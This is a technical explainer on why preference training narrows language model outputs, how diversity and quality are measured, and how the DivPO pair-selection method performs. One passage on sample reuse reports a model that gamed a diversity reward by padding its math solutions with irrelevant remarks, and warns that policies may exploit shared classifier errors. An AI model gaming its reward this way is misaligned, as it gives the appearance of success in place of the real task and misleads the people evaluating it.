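# Training objectives that preserve diversity during preference optimization of language models

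## How preference training narrows a model's answers

Preference optimization is a stage of training that pushes a language model towards responses people prefer. Afterwards, the model usually returns fewer distinct answers to a repeated prompt than it did before. Researchers have proposed training objectives to prevent or reverse this loss of diversity. Most of them alter one of a few formulas, and a good part of the narrowing follows from those formulas.

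A language model generates text one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. For each position, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software running it samples one, which means picking a token at random in proportion to those probabilities. Multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of a whole response. A model therefore defines a probability distribution π(y | x) over responses y to a prompt x, called a policy in reinforcement learning.

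A base model has learned only to continue text from a large corpus. Turning it into an instruct model, which answers questions in a chat window, usually takes three more steps, which *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) describes as the standard pipeline. First, in supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate demonstrations of good answers. Next, annotators compare two responses to the same prompt and label one chosen and the other rejected. From many such preference pairs, a second model, the reward model, learns to predict how much people would like a response, expressed as a single score. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its responses earn higher scores. The whole procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

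The narrowing is easy to see in finished models. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open instruct model from Meta, to invent a random person, and more than 10% of the people it invented had the first name Astrid. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, asked the larger Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct where to shop for a leather wallet, and all four sampled answers were "Amazon". One way to seek more varied answers is to raise the sampling temperature, which flattens the token probabilities during generation. When Lanchantin and colleagues did this for the invented people, quality fell sharply, which is one reason to look for a remedy in training instead.

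### The objective and its optimum

Reward alone is a poor objective because, if one response has the highest reward, the policy with the highest expected reward always produces that response. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) argues that this would be undesirable even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, since a language model should be able to write more than one thing.

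Developers therefore add a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model, π_ref, which is normally the language model as it stood before this stage of training. The KL-regularized objective is to maximize, averaged over prompts,

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref), with y sampled from π,

where r is the reward and

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y | x) log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ).

This quantity, the reverse KL divergence, is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows when the policy often produces responses that are improbable under the reference. The coefficient β sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives 0.01 to 0.1 as the usual range for β.

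The best policy under this objective has an exact form:

π_β(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over all responses and makes the probabilities add up to one. For each prompt, the objective equals β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π_β). The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π_β, so π_β maximizes the objective. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) conclude in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that training on this objective amounts to matching the target distribution π_β. If π_β is narrow, better optimization will only produce a narrower model.

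To see when that happens, suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, with reference probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A and B earn a reward of 1 and C earns 0.9. The optimum at three values of β is as follows.

| Answer | Reward | Reference | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.6 | 0.606 | 0.640 | 0.667 |
| B | 1 | 0.3 | 0.303 | 0.320 | 0.333 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.091 | 0.039 | 0.000005 |

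C is nearly as good as the other two, and at β = 0.01 it has all but vanished. The reason is that the reward enters through an exponential. For any two responses,

log( π_β(y₁) / π_β(y₂) ) = log( π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂) ) + ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) ) / β,

so a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies C's odds against A by e⁻¹, about 0.37, when β is 0.1, and by e⁻¹⁰, about 0.000045, when β is 0.01. GX-Chen and colleagues work out the same gap for β = 0.001, a value they describe as common in reinforcement learning, and get a factor of more than 10⁴³.

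A reward gap of 0.1 corresponds to only a slight human preference. Reward models usually assume the Bradley-Terry model of choice, in which the probability that people prefer y₁ to y₂ is σ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). With rewards of 1 and 0.9, annotators would prefer A to C in 52.5% of comparisons. The optimum at β = 0.01 turns this nearly even split into near-certainty.

A and B, by contrast, have equal rewards, so the second term of the ratio formula is zero and they keep the reference's 2:1 ratio at every β. The penalty thus keeps B from disappearing, but the reward does not raise B to A's level. To become as likely as A, B would need an additional reward of β log 2, which is about 0.07 at β = 0.1. The gap hardly matters in this example, but it matters a great deal if the reference makes one good answer a thousand times likelier than another, because the optimum preserves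 that ratio too. GX-Chen and colleagues note that reinforcement learning on mathematics typically gives a reward of 1 for any correct answer and 0 for any wrong one. A rare correct solution then becomes more likely relative to wrong answers, but not relative to a common correct solution.

Whether the 2:1 ratio is a fault depends on what the model is for. Lanchantin and colleagues want responses with equal rewards to be equally likely, and those with nearly equal rewards to have nearly equal probabilities. Someone who wants the model to reflect how often people give each answer may prefer to keep the reference model's ratio, provided that ratio is accurate.

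Without the KL term, nothing preserves even that ratio. Expected reward is P(A) + P(B) + 0.9 P(C), which reaches its maximum of 1 whenever C has probability zero. A policy that always answers A is optimal, and so is one that always answers B or one that splits its answers evenly between the two. Lanchantin and colleagues describe this as a basic cause of collapse. The objective has no term that favours the even split, so the outcome depends on where training starts and which answers are sampled during training.

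### Two ways to train towards it

Two algorithms recur throughout the research on diversity. The first is direct preference optimization, or DPO, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced as a way to learn from preference pairs without a reinforcement learning step. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the derivation. It starts from the optimum above and solves for the reward:

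r(x, y) = β log( π_β(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x).

Any policy is therefore the optimum for some reward, and one can read that reward off the policy's own probabilities. Putting the expression into the Bradley-Terry model makes the awkward term β log Z(x) cancel, because it is the same for both responses in a pair. What remains is a loss that involves only the policy, the reference model and the labels. With y_c for the chosen response and y_r for the rejected one, it is

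L = −log σ( β log( π(y_c | x) / π_ref(y_c | x) ) − β log( π(y_r | x) / π_ref(y_r | x) ) ).

Minimizing L raises the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's, compared with that ratio under the reference model. DPO is derived from the same optimum, so it behaves as the table shows. If annotators prefer A to C 52.5% of the time and β is 0.01, the loss is lowest when C's odds against A are e⁻¹⁰ times their value under the reference model. If every annotator picks A over C, the loss has no minimum and keeps falling as C's share shrinks towards zero.

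The second algorithm is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. For each prompt it samples a group of n responses, scores them, and gives each an advantage

A_i = ( r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_n) ) / std(r₁, …, r_n).

Training then raises the probability of responses with positive advantages and lowers that of the others, usually with a KL penalty. In a group of four samples, A, A, B and C, with rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0.9, the mean reward is 0.975 and the standard deviation is about 0.043. A and B therefore each receive an advantage of about 0.58, and C receives −1.73. The calculation does not account for A appearing twice as often as B. If C's reward were 0, the advantages would be the same, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards. Li and colleagues drop that division in their method because, they argue, it amplifies noise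 when rewards are finely graded. A group that contains only As and Bs gives no signal, since every reward equals the mean.

### Evidence from trained models

All of this concerns the optimum, but Kirk and colleagues (ICLR 2024) supplied the standard evidence that trained models lose diversity too. They trained LLaMA 7B to summarize Reddit posts, first by supervised fine-tuning and then by RLHF with β = 0.05, and sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. Automatic measures of diversity in wording and meaning both showed that summaries of the same post were much more alike after RLHF than after supervised fine-tuning alone. The same happened with a second family of models, OPT. At 6.7 billion parameters, the wording diversity score fell from 0.79 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.07 after RLHF, and the meaning diversity score fell from 0.45 to 0.06. GPT-4, used as a judge, rated the RLHF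 summaries as better.

The finding did not hold in every test. For LLaMA, a third measure, which counts contradictions between summaries, showed no meaningful difference. Early tests on general instruction-following also showed none, perhaps because the measures suit short texts. When Kirk and colleagues varied β from 0.01 to 1, a stronger penalty lowered diversity, and generally quality as well. This is more puzzling because, by the formula, a stronger penalty should keep the policy closer to the fine-tuned model and so preserve more of its variety.

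More recent work does find the predicted effect. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models on questions with two defensible answers, always labelling the same side as preferred. With a weaker penalty, the trained side became more dominant and the models became harder to steer to the other side by explicit instruction, under both RLHF and DPO. These results do not flatly contradict the earlier experiment, which measured the spread of free-form summaries rather than the share of one answer out of two. Still, it seems unwise to rely on β to control diversity in practice.

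A real network may be unable to represent the optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses this case for rewards of 0 and 1 and predicts that a small β then favours collapse, even where the ideal optimum is varied, because the objective trades accuracy against closeness to the reference. For example, a task might have a thousand correct answers, equally likely under the reference. One attainable policy spreads over all of them and is right 99% of the time, while another repeats a single answer and is right 99.9% of the time. The repetitive policy's KL divergence is larger by about log 1000, or 6.9. Its accuracy advantage of 0.009, divided by β, is 0.9 at β = 0.01 and 9 at β = 0.001, so the repetitive policy scores higher only at the smaller β.

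Some of the narrowing happens before preference training, during supervised fine-tuning. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured diversity of meaning at each stage of Olmo 3, a family of models with public weights and training data, across 15 tasks at the 7-billion-parameter size. In the version that reasons at length before answering, supervised fine-tuning removed 62% of the base model's diversity and DPO another 4%. In the version that answers directly, the figures were 38% and 23%. Karouzos and colleagues link the reasoning version's larger early loss to its training on the outputs of just two other models. Both versions ended with little more than a third of the base model's diversity.

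Their results also temper the argument about the missing KL term, because diversity does not always collapse without it. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning stage uses no KL penalty, yet models that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average. Some of the measured drop in diversity is harmless, since a model that stops making varied mistakes scores as less diverse. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct outputs, 83% of the drop remained on IFEval, a test of following formatting instructions, and 38% remained on the programming test MBPP.

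A method can intervene in five places to keep more useful variety. It can change the preference pairs, for instance by labelling B as chosen where ordinary selection would have taken A, and leave the DPO loss unchanged. It can change the regularizer. Slocum and colleagues criticize the KL penalty for tying the policy's spread to its closeness to the reference, and other researchers have replaced reverse KL with forward KL or another divergence. It can change the reward by adding a bonus for being different, so that B scores higher than A in a group full of As. It can start with a target distribution in which A and B are equally likely and derive an objective whose optimum has that property. Finally, a search outside the model can collect good answers that differ from one another, which can be fed back as training data.

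## How diversity and quality are measured

Evaluating any of these interventions requires measuring at least how much a model's responses vary and how good they are. Researchers measure both in several ways, and the diversity measures disagree often enough to affect which training method looks best. Most diversity measures compare several responses to the same prompt. Some instead measure variety within a single response, which is a different property because a model can use a rich vocabulary and still tell the same story every time.

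### Repeated wording

The simplest measures count n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. Distinct-n divides the number of different n-grams by the total number, so a value of 1 means no n-gram repeats. With n = 1, it is the type-token ratio, the share of words that are different. These counts need no trained model, but they ignore meaning. Paraphrasing an answer raises them, while two sentences that differ in one crucial word share most of their n-grams. When Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with ordinary GRPO, the number of semantically different answers in ten samples fell from 5.28 to 2.08, while the score for distinct 4-grams fell only from 93.9% to 92.8%.

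Compression can also detect repetition. A program such as gzip shortens a file by replacing repeated strings, so it shortens repetitive text more. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) defines the compression ratio as the length of a set of texts before compression divided by its length afterwards. A higher ratio means less diversity, the reverse of distinct-n. *Diverse, not Short* (Deshpande, Ghose and colleagues, 2025) reports a ratio of about 2.6 for short stories by Llama-3.1-8B, so compression reduced the text to 38% of its length.

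The ratio is quick to compute even for large collections, where comparing every pair of texts becomes impractical. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) recommends it because it correlates strongly with other scores in use. The paper also suggests reporting self-BLEU, which measures the n-gram overlap between each text and the others, because it correlates only weakly with the ratio. Neither measure detects when two texts express the same idea in different words.

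### Distance between embeddings

An embedding model converts a text into a list of numbers, or vector, so that texts with similar meanings tend to get vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures their similarity, and one minus the cosine serves as a distance. Averaging the distance over all pairs of responses gives a diversity score for the set. Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026), in *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*, score each response r_i by its nearest neighbour instead:

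D(r_i) = 1 − max over j ≠ i of cos( E(r_i), E(r_j) ),

where E is the embedding model. One close match is enough to bring a response's score near zero, however far away the others lie.

Deshpande and colleagues measure diversity within a single response. Their main metric, Divergent Semantic Integration (DSI), is the average distance between the embeddings of its words.

Embedding distances can detect a paraphrase, but they do not show how far apart two answers must be for a reader to call them different. The values may also fall within a narrow range. In Deshpande and colleagues' tests, 90% of the stories had a DSI between 0.84 and 0.87. BERTScore, another embedding-based measure, did not separate human-written from model-written text at all in *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*.

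### NoveltyBench and distinct_k

In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) count two responses as different if someone who has read one would probably benefit from reading the other. A story retold with only the character names changed therefore does not count as different. Equivalent responses form one semantic class, and distinct_k is the number of classes among k responses to a prompt.

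The benchmark has 1,100 prompts. Zhang and colleagues wrote 100 of them, covering random choices (rolling an imaginary 20-sided die), facts with many valid answers (an African capital), creative writing (a riddle) and opinions (the best car to buy in 2023). They took the other 1,000 from WildChat, a collection of a million real conversations with ChatGPT. GPT-4o selected the prompts that allow several good answers, and its choices matched the researchers' labels on 85% of a sample of 100.

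Eight of the researchers also answered the 100 curated prompts. Because all eight belonged to one institution, the researchers treat the variety in their answers as a low estimate of human variety. When asked about the best car, each person named a different one. GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid in all five of its answers printed in the paper.

To sort responses automatically, Zhang and colleagues labelled 1,100 pairs of responses as equivalent or different. They trained a classifier, based on the small language model DeBERTa, on 1,000 pairs and tested it on the other 100. The main text gives its accuracy as 79%, or about one error in every five pairs, but an appendix gives 71%. Li and colleagues also report 79%.

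In the standard test, a model writes ten responses to each prompt at temperature 1. The scoring program takes them in turn, compares each with one randomly chosen member of every existing class, and puts it in the first class that matches. If none matches, the response starts a new class. The number of classes can depend on the order of the responses, because the classifier may match A with B and B with C but not A with C.

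A second score, utility_k, adds quality:

utility_k = (1 − p) / (1 − pᵏ) × Σ_i pⁱ⁻¹ · new_i · u_i.

Here new_i is 1 if response i is the first in its class and 0 otherwise, and u_i is its quality from 1 to 10. Zhang and colleagues get the quality from a reward model, whose scores they rescaled to match the distribution of GPT-4's ratings. The patience p, normally 0.8, is the probability that a user asks for another response after each one. If all ten responses have quality 10 but fall into only three classes, the utility at p = 0.8 is 5.5 when the new classes appear at positions 1, 2 and 3, and 3.0 when they appear at positions 1, 8 and 10. Li and colleagues set p to 1, which weights all positions equally, so their utilities are not comparable with the original ones.

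In a comparison of 20 models available in early 2025, ten responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell into 1.76 classes on average (its distinct_k), and ten from GPT-4o fell into 2.88. The much smaller Llama-3.2-1B averaged 6.74 classes, but its utility was 2.81, below GPT-4o's 3.27. A high distinct_k may therefore come partly from bad answers that differ from one another.

The classes can also be too fine. In an example from Samuel and colleagues, ten invented monsters counted as eight distinct answers, although all were ghostly children with much the same backstory. Small differences between papers also mean little, since Zhang and colleagues measured 2.49 classes for Llama-3.3-70B and Li and colleagues measured 2.95 for the same model. Zhang and colleagues leave open how much diversity users want, and a consistent car recommendation may suit some users.

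### pass@k

Where a program can check answers, as in mathematics and coding, the usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Drawing exactly k answers would give only a noisy yes or no for each problem. Researchers therefore draw a larger number, n, count the c correct ones, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. They then average over problems. *CodeGen* (2022) uses n = 200 for k up to 100, and Li and colleagues use n = 256 for k up to 128.

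The fraction in the formula is the share of all possible groups of k answers that contain no correct one. If each answer is correct with probability q, any such group has no correct answer with probability (1 − q)ᵏ. The average over groups has the same expected value, so the estimate is unbiased. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which proposed this formula, found that a simpler estimate, 1 − (1 − c/n)ᵏ, which replaces q with the observed success rate c/n, is consistently too low. With 2 correct answers out of 10 and k = 5, the simpler estimate gives 0.67 and the unbiased formula gives 0.78.

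pass@k mixes variety with accuracy. Suppose one model always solves the same half of the problems and always fails the rest, while another solves every problem on half its attempts. Both have a pass@1 of 0.5, but the first stays at 0.5 for pass@10 and the second reaches 0.999. The rise from pass@1 to pass@k is thus more informative about variety than pass@k alone. It still does not distinguish a model that finds many correct solutions from one that repeats a single correct solution. Test size matters as well. Three of the four mathematics tests that Li and colleagues use have only 30 problems, so a single problem can move a score by 3.3 percentage points.

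### Ten answers scored three ways

Samuel and colleagues list ten answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to the request "Name one style of combat sports". Six are "One style of combat sports is boxing", two are just "Boxing", and the other two are "Karate" and "Judo". The table compares these answers with an imaginary set of ten sentences that all recommend boxing but share no four-word sequence. Answers are grouped into classes as a reader would group them, and any real combat sport counts as correct.

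| Ten answers | Distinct-4 | distinct₁₀ | pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the model gave them | 4 of 24 runs (17%) | 3 | 1 |
| Ten differently worded sentences about boxing | 100% | 1 | 1 |

The boxing sentences score far higher than the model's own answers on distinct-4 but far lower on distinct₁₀. Both sets have a pass@k of 1 because every answer is correct. Distinct₁₀ is more useful for someone looking for a sport to try, while distinct-4 is more useful for someone collecting varied phrasings.

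### Quality and safety scores

The quality measure that is easiest to compute is the average score a reward model gives to the responses. In AlpacaEval 2.0, a language model judge compares a model's response with one from GPT-4-turbo on each of 805 prompts, and the result is the share of wins, often adjusted for length. Arena-Hard uses similar comparisons on harder prompts, but the prompts and opponents vary between papers, so the win rates do too. In MTBench, a judge model rates answers to 80 multi-turn questions from 1 to 10. IFEval uses about 500 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum length or a required keyword, and measures how often a response meets all the requirements in its prompt. HarmBench measures the share of harmful requests that a model fulfils, so a lower score is better.

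Most of these tests score one response per prompt, so they don't penalize a model that always gives the same good answer. Zhang and colleagues examined 67 benchmark papers from two recent conferences and found that over 90% judged models on a single or best response.

### Length

Longer texts inevitably reuse words, so most lexical measures give short texts higher scores. The ten answers about combat sports contain 46 words, 9 of them different, for a type-token ratio of 0.20. Cutting each answer to the name of the sport raises the ratio to 0.30, though the recommendations are the same.

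Deshpande and colleagues found that this bias can shape training data. They had Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-2-7B write very short stories, then rewrite each one more creatively at the same length. They first selected preference pairs from these drafts using their own version of Lanchantin and colleagues' DivPO, which pairs a diverse high-scoring response with a less diverse low-scoring one. The chosen stories were on average 50 words shorter than the rejected ones.

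Their alternative always takes the second draft as chosen and the first as rejected, and keeps a pair only if it meets four conditions. The second draft must have higher entropy and a higher reward-model score than the first, and must score at least as well as the median first draft. The two drafts must also differ by no more than five words. DPO on 3,000 such pairs raised the DSI of Llama's stories from 0.8515 to 0.8581, whereas the DivPO pairs left it almost unchanged. Four annotators, two of them members of the project, judged the new stories more diverse than DivPO's in 52% to 73% of comparisons.

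The length control only partly worked. Llama's stories averaged 123 words before training, 139 after training on the length-matched pairs, and 111 after DivPO. DSI tends to favour longer texts, so some of the gain may come from length. A measure that Deshpande and colleagues call Diversity Decile is more persuasive. It ranks each story only against others with the same number of words, using a reference collection of 800,000. Olmo-2-7B still improved on most lexical measures after this correction, though its quality dropped slightly.

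But DivPO does not always shorten responses. When Samuel and colleagues implemented it with a different diversity score, Llama's answers on NoveltyBench grew from 131 to 182 words. Diversity scores are therefore hard to interpret without response lengths. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* advises reporting both, and suggests cutting all texts to the length of the shortest as a crude correction.

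### Sample size and reuse

The number of responses matters in much the same way. A fair 20-sided die shows on average 20 × (1 − 0.95ᵏ) different numbers in k rolls, which is 8.0 in ten rolls and 19.9 in a hundred. The share of unique results falls from 80% to 20%, even though the die is equally random in both cases. When Deshpande and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B for 100 invented people, 65% of the first names were unique, but this figure is not comparable with one from a sample of 1,000. For the same reason, Zhang and colleagues drew eight responses per prompt, instead of the usual ten, when they compared models with their eight human writers. A perfectly random model would average about 8 on NoveltyBench's die-roll prompt, so 10 is not the right target for every prompt in the benchmark.

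A diversity measure can also serve as a training reward, but a high score on it is then weaker evidence of diversity. Training reinforces whatever raises the score, including outputs that the measure wrongly counts as diverse. When Li and colleagues rewarded a model for unusual 4-grams in its math solutions, the model padded them with irrelevant remarks.

Overlap between the training reward and the test metric is harder to see when both use trained classifiers. Li and colleagues' own method rewards a response when a classifier labels it as different from other responses to the same prompt. They trained that classifier on NoveltyBench's human annotations, then tested the resulting models on NoveltyBench, whose classifier was trained on the same annotations. The two classifiers probably share some errors, and a policy that learned to exploit those errors would also score higher on the test.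 Samuel and colleagues' results are less exposed to this problem because they chose training pairs by embedding distance and tested with distinct_k.

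## Choosing preference pairs that favour rare good answers

The outcome of DPO depends on both the loss and the responses used in the pairs. When a reward model supplies the labels, developers often sample several responses to a prompt, then label the highest-scoring one as chosen and the lowest-scoring one as rejected. This method ignores how common each response is. If a model keeps giving one good answer, that answer will usually be among the candidates and will often be chosen.

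Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO) keeps the DPO loss but changes how preference pairs are selected. It pairs a good, rare response with a poor, common one. Lanchantin and colleagues, who proposed it, believe it was the first method to select pairs for both quality and diversity.

### How DivPO builds a pair

For each training prompt, the procedure has five steps.

1. Sample N responses from the model.
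2. Give each response a reward, using a reward model or a rule that a program can check.
3. Form a high-reward pool and a low-reward pool, with a threshold ρ that sets how far each one extends.
4. Take the most diverse response in the high pool as chosen and the least diverse response in the low pool as rejected.
5. Train on the pair with the ordinary DPO loss.

The threshold is a percentage of the distance between the lowest reward, r_min, and the highest, r_max:

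high pool: r ≥ r_max − ρ (r_max − r_min)

low pool: r ≤ r_min + ρ (r_max − r_min)

At ρ = 0, the pools hold only the best and the worst response, so DivPO pairs those two. At ρ = 50%, the pools meet halfway between the highest and lowest rewards, so every response belongs to one of them. Below 50%, responses with rewards in the middle may go unused.

Suppose a user asks for a hobby for a retired teacher and the model gives seven answers, with these invented rewards and probabilities.

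| Answer | Reward | Probability under the model |
|---|---|---|
| Gardening | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Painting | 0.87 | 0.15 |
| Bookbinding | 0.84 | 0.01 |
| Beekeeping | 0.70 | 0.004 |
| Collecting barcodes | 0.55 | 0.0005 |
| Watching television | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| Shouting at pigeons | 0.10 | 0.0001 |

The rewards span 0.80, so at ρ = 30% the high pool starts at 0.90 − 0.24 = 0.66 and contains the first four answers. The low pool ends at 0.34 and contains the last two. If less probable answers count as more diverse, beekeeping becomes the chosen answer and watching television the rejected one, though other thresholds give other pairs.

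| ρ | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gardening | Shouting at pigeons |
| 10% | Bookbinding | Shouting at pigeons |
| 30% | Beekeeping | Watching television |
| 50% | Collecting barcodes | Watching television |

A higher ρ lets rarer answers into the high-reward pool, but also worse ones. The rarest answer, shouting at pigeons, is never chosen because its reward is too low to enter that pool.

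The DPO loss compares the policy with the reference model, and the two are identical when training starts. Every pair therefore starts with the same loss, log 2, however improbable its chosen response is. Training initially favours beekeeping over television as strongly as it would favour gardening over television. At ρ = 30%, gardening is neither chosen nor rejected, so its share falls only if answers such as beekeeping take probability from it.

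DivPO sets both cut-offs relative to the pool. If all seven hobbies had been good but had slightly different rewards, it would still have rejected one of them. It would also choose an answer from a pool in which every answer was poor.

### Three measures of rarity

DivPO works with any measure that can rank the responses in a pool. Lanchantin and colleagues tried three.

The first measure of diversity is −log π(y | x), which uses the model's own probability for the response. It needs no second model and adds little computation to ordinary DPO, which has to sample and score the same pool anyway. However, it doesn't distinguish a new idea from a misspelling or a strange turn of phrase, since any of these can make a response improbable. Extra length can too, because each further token multiplies the probability by a number no greater than one.

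The second measure is word frequency. A program counts how often each word occurs in the pool, then averages those counts over the words of each response. If the high pool contains "witness global", "witness gaze" and "prophecy mirage", the averages are 1.5, 1.5 and 1, so the third response is the most diverse. Unlike the model's probability, this measure depends entirely on which other responses are in the pool.

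The third uses a language model as judge. The judge is given the responses in the high pool and prompted to pick the most unique one, with attention to unique words, word rarity and phrase structure. A similar prompt is used to pick the least unique response in the low pool. The judge in the story experiments was Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, about fifty times the size of the model being trained. These instructions direct the judge mainly towards wording, although it could in principle recognize the same idea in different words.

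### Offline and online training

In offline training, the model generates all the candidate responses before training begins. In online training, the current version of the model generates new candidates at every step, which takes more compute because sampling and scoring continue throughout.

For DivPO, the choice between offline and online training also affects which answers count as rare. In offline training, rarity is always measured against the starting model. If training makes beekeeping the most common answer, it is still the chosen answer in the existing pairs, and the loss keeps falling as beekeeping becomes more likely relative to the rejected answer. In online training, beekeeping would no longer count as rare once the model gave it often, and another good hobby would be chosen instead.

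Ordinary DPO has no such correction. When training makes a common answer more likely, that answer appears more often among the next candidates and is more likely to be chosen again. Eventually the candidates may become nearly identical. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) describes this stage in online DPO, where the chosen and rejected responses hardly differ and the pairs stop being informative.

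Online training can nevertheless improve quality. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared offline and online versions of ordinary DPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 27.3% before training to 53.2% with offline DPO and 83.1% with online DPO. It was still 81.6% when the model generating the candidates was updated only every ten training steps, so most of the benefit does not require candidates from the very latest model. These runs did not include DivPO, but they show that offline DPO is a fairly weak baseline for it.

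### Invented people

Lanchantin and colleagues tested DivPO both ways on only one task, the request to invent a person, which had so often produced the name Astrid. The model had to give a first name, a city and an occupation in JSON, a structured text format that programs can read. The reward was 1 for valid JSON and 0 for anything else. Because there are only two possible rewards, every valid answer falls into the high pool for any ρ below 100%, so the choice of which valid answer to promote depends only on the diversity measure.

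For each attribute, the diversity score is the number of different values divided by the number of valid outputs. The table gives the average score over the three attributes. The last column is that average multiplied by the share of valid outputs, which gives the number of different values per 100 attempts.

| Model | Valid outputs | Different values among valid outputs | Different values per 100 attempts |
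|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (start) | 45.5% | 24.07% | 11.0 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 1.22% | 1.2 |
| DPO, offline | 99.3% | 20.44% | 20.3 |
| DivPO, offline, word frequency | 98.7% | 45.01% | 44.4 |
| DivPO, offline, probability | 97.3% | 45.73% | 44.5 |
| DPO, online | 99.99% | 8.54% | 8.5 |
| DivPO, online, word frequency | 99.8% | 54.14% | 54.0 |
| DivPO, online, probability | 98.3% | 46.28% | 45.5 |

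The paper's abstract describes this result as 45.6% more diverse attributes, which is the difference in percentage points between online DivPO's score of 54.14% and online DPO's 8.54%. The first score is 6.3 times the second, so the abstract's figure understates the relative gap.

The starting model's share of different values, 24.07%, is too high for a fair comparison with the trained models, whose outputs were nearly all valid. Fewer than half of the starting model's outputs were valid, and a smaller sample inflates this share. Its figure of 11.0 per 100 attempts is too low, because invalid attempts contributed no people. With as many valid outputs as the trained models, the starting model would fall between the two figures.

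Online DPO falls below that range, so it lost diversity. Every version of DivPO is far above the range, so DivPO increased diversity. Offline DPO, at 20.3, falls inside the range, so we can't tell from these numbers whether it narrowed the model's answers.

Online training clearly improved DivPO when word frequency was the diversity criterion, but barely improved it when probability was. The two online runs are not a clean comparison of the criteria, because the evaluated checkpoint came from step 350 for word frequency and step 50 for probability. The main comparison, with online DPO, is less affected because the DPO checkpoint came from step 400.

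Lanchantin and colleagues used ArmoRM, an open reward model, as a second measure of quality. Its average scores ranged only from 0.134 to 0.142 across all the models, including GPT-4o and the starting model, so they are of little help in judging whether the more varied people are also plausible.

### Story keywords

In a harder test, where quality is a matter of degree, Lanchantin and colleagues gave the model a story title and asked for five words to use in the story. They trained each version offline for 1,000 steps using ArmoRM rewards, then sampled 16 lists for each test title. The diversity score is the number of different words in the 16 lists, out of 80. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which ArmoRM scored the trained model above the starting model. In the table, DivPO uses the probability criterion.

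| Model | Different words | Mean reward | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (start) | 47.8 | 0.1178 | – |
| DPO | 31.1 | 0.1759 | 83.5% |
| DivPO, ρ = 1% | 26.2 | 0.1752 | 87.9% |
| DivPO, ρ = 10% | 34.3 | 0.1716 | 84.1% |
| DivPO, ρ = 20% | 44.4 | 0.1645 | 75.9% |
| DivPO, ρ = 30% | 54.3 | 0.1645 | 67.7% |
| DivPO, ρ = 40% | 64.6 | 0.1579 | 53.7% |
| DivPO, ρ = 50% | 72.1 | 0.1446 | 39.7% |

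At ρ = 30%, DivPO produced 74.6% more different words than DPO, with a mean reward only 6.4% lower. The 74.6% is a relative gain, unlike the 45.6% for invented people, so the two are not comparable. For the title "The Eyes of the World", the DPO model used 31 different words, and "witness" appeared 11 times. The DivPO model used 58, none of them more than five times, and the two sets had the same mean reward.

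The setting that gave the 74.6% gain had a win rate of 67.7%, against 83.5% for DPO, although the abstract describes DivPO's win rates as similar to those of standard methods. At ρ = 10%, where the win rates are similar, DivPO produced only about 10% more distinct words.

Even that smaller gain is uncertain. Selection at ρ = 1% should be almost the same as best-against-worst selection, yet the model trained with it produced about five fewer different words than the DPO model. Something other than the preference for rare answers must have caused this difference, perhaps a training setting or ordinary variation between runs. The difference is larger than the three-word gain at ρ = 10%, though much smaller than the 23-word gain at ρ = 30%.

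The mean reward also depends on how often a model meets the length requirement, because Lanchantin and colleagues set the reward to 0 for any list that broke it. A model that often breaks it has a low average even if its other lists are good. This probably explains how DivPO at ρ = 50% can have a higher mean reward than the starting model and still lose about 60% of the comparisons. Some of the 39.6% improvement in quality over the starting model that the paper reports for ρ = 30% may also come from meeting the length requirement more often.

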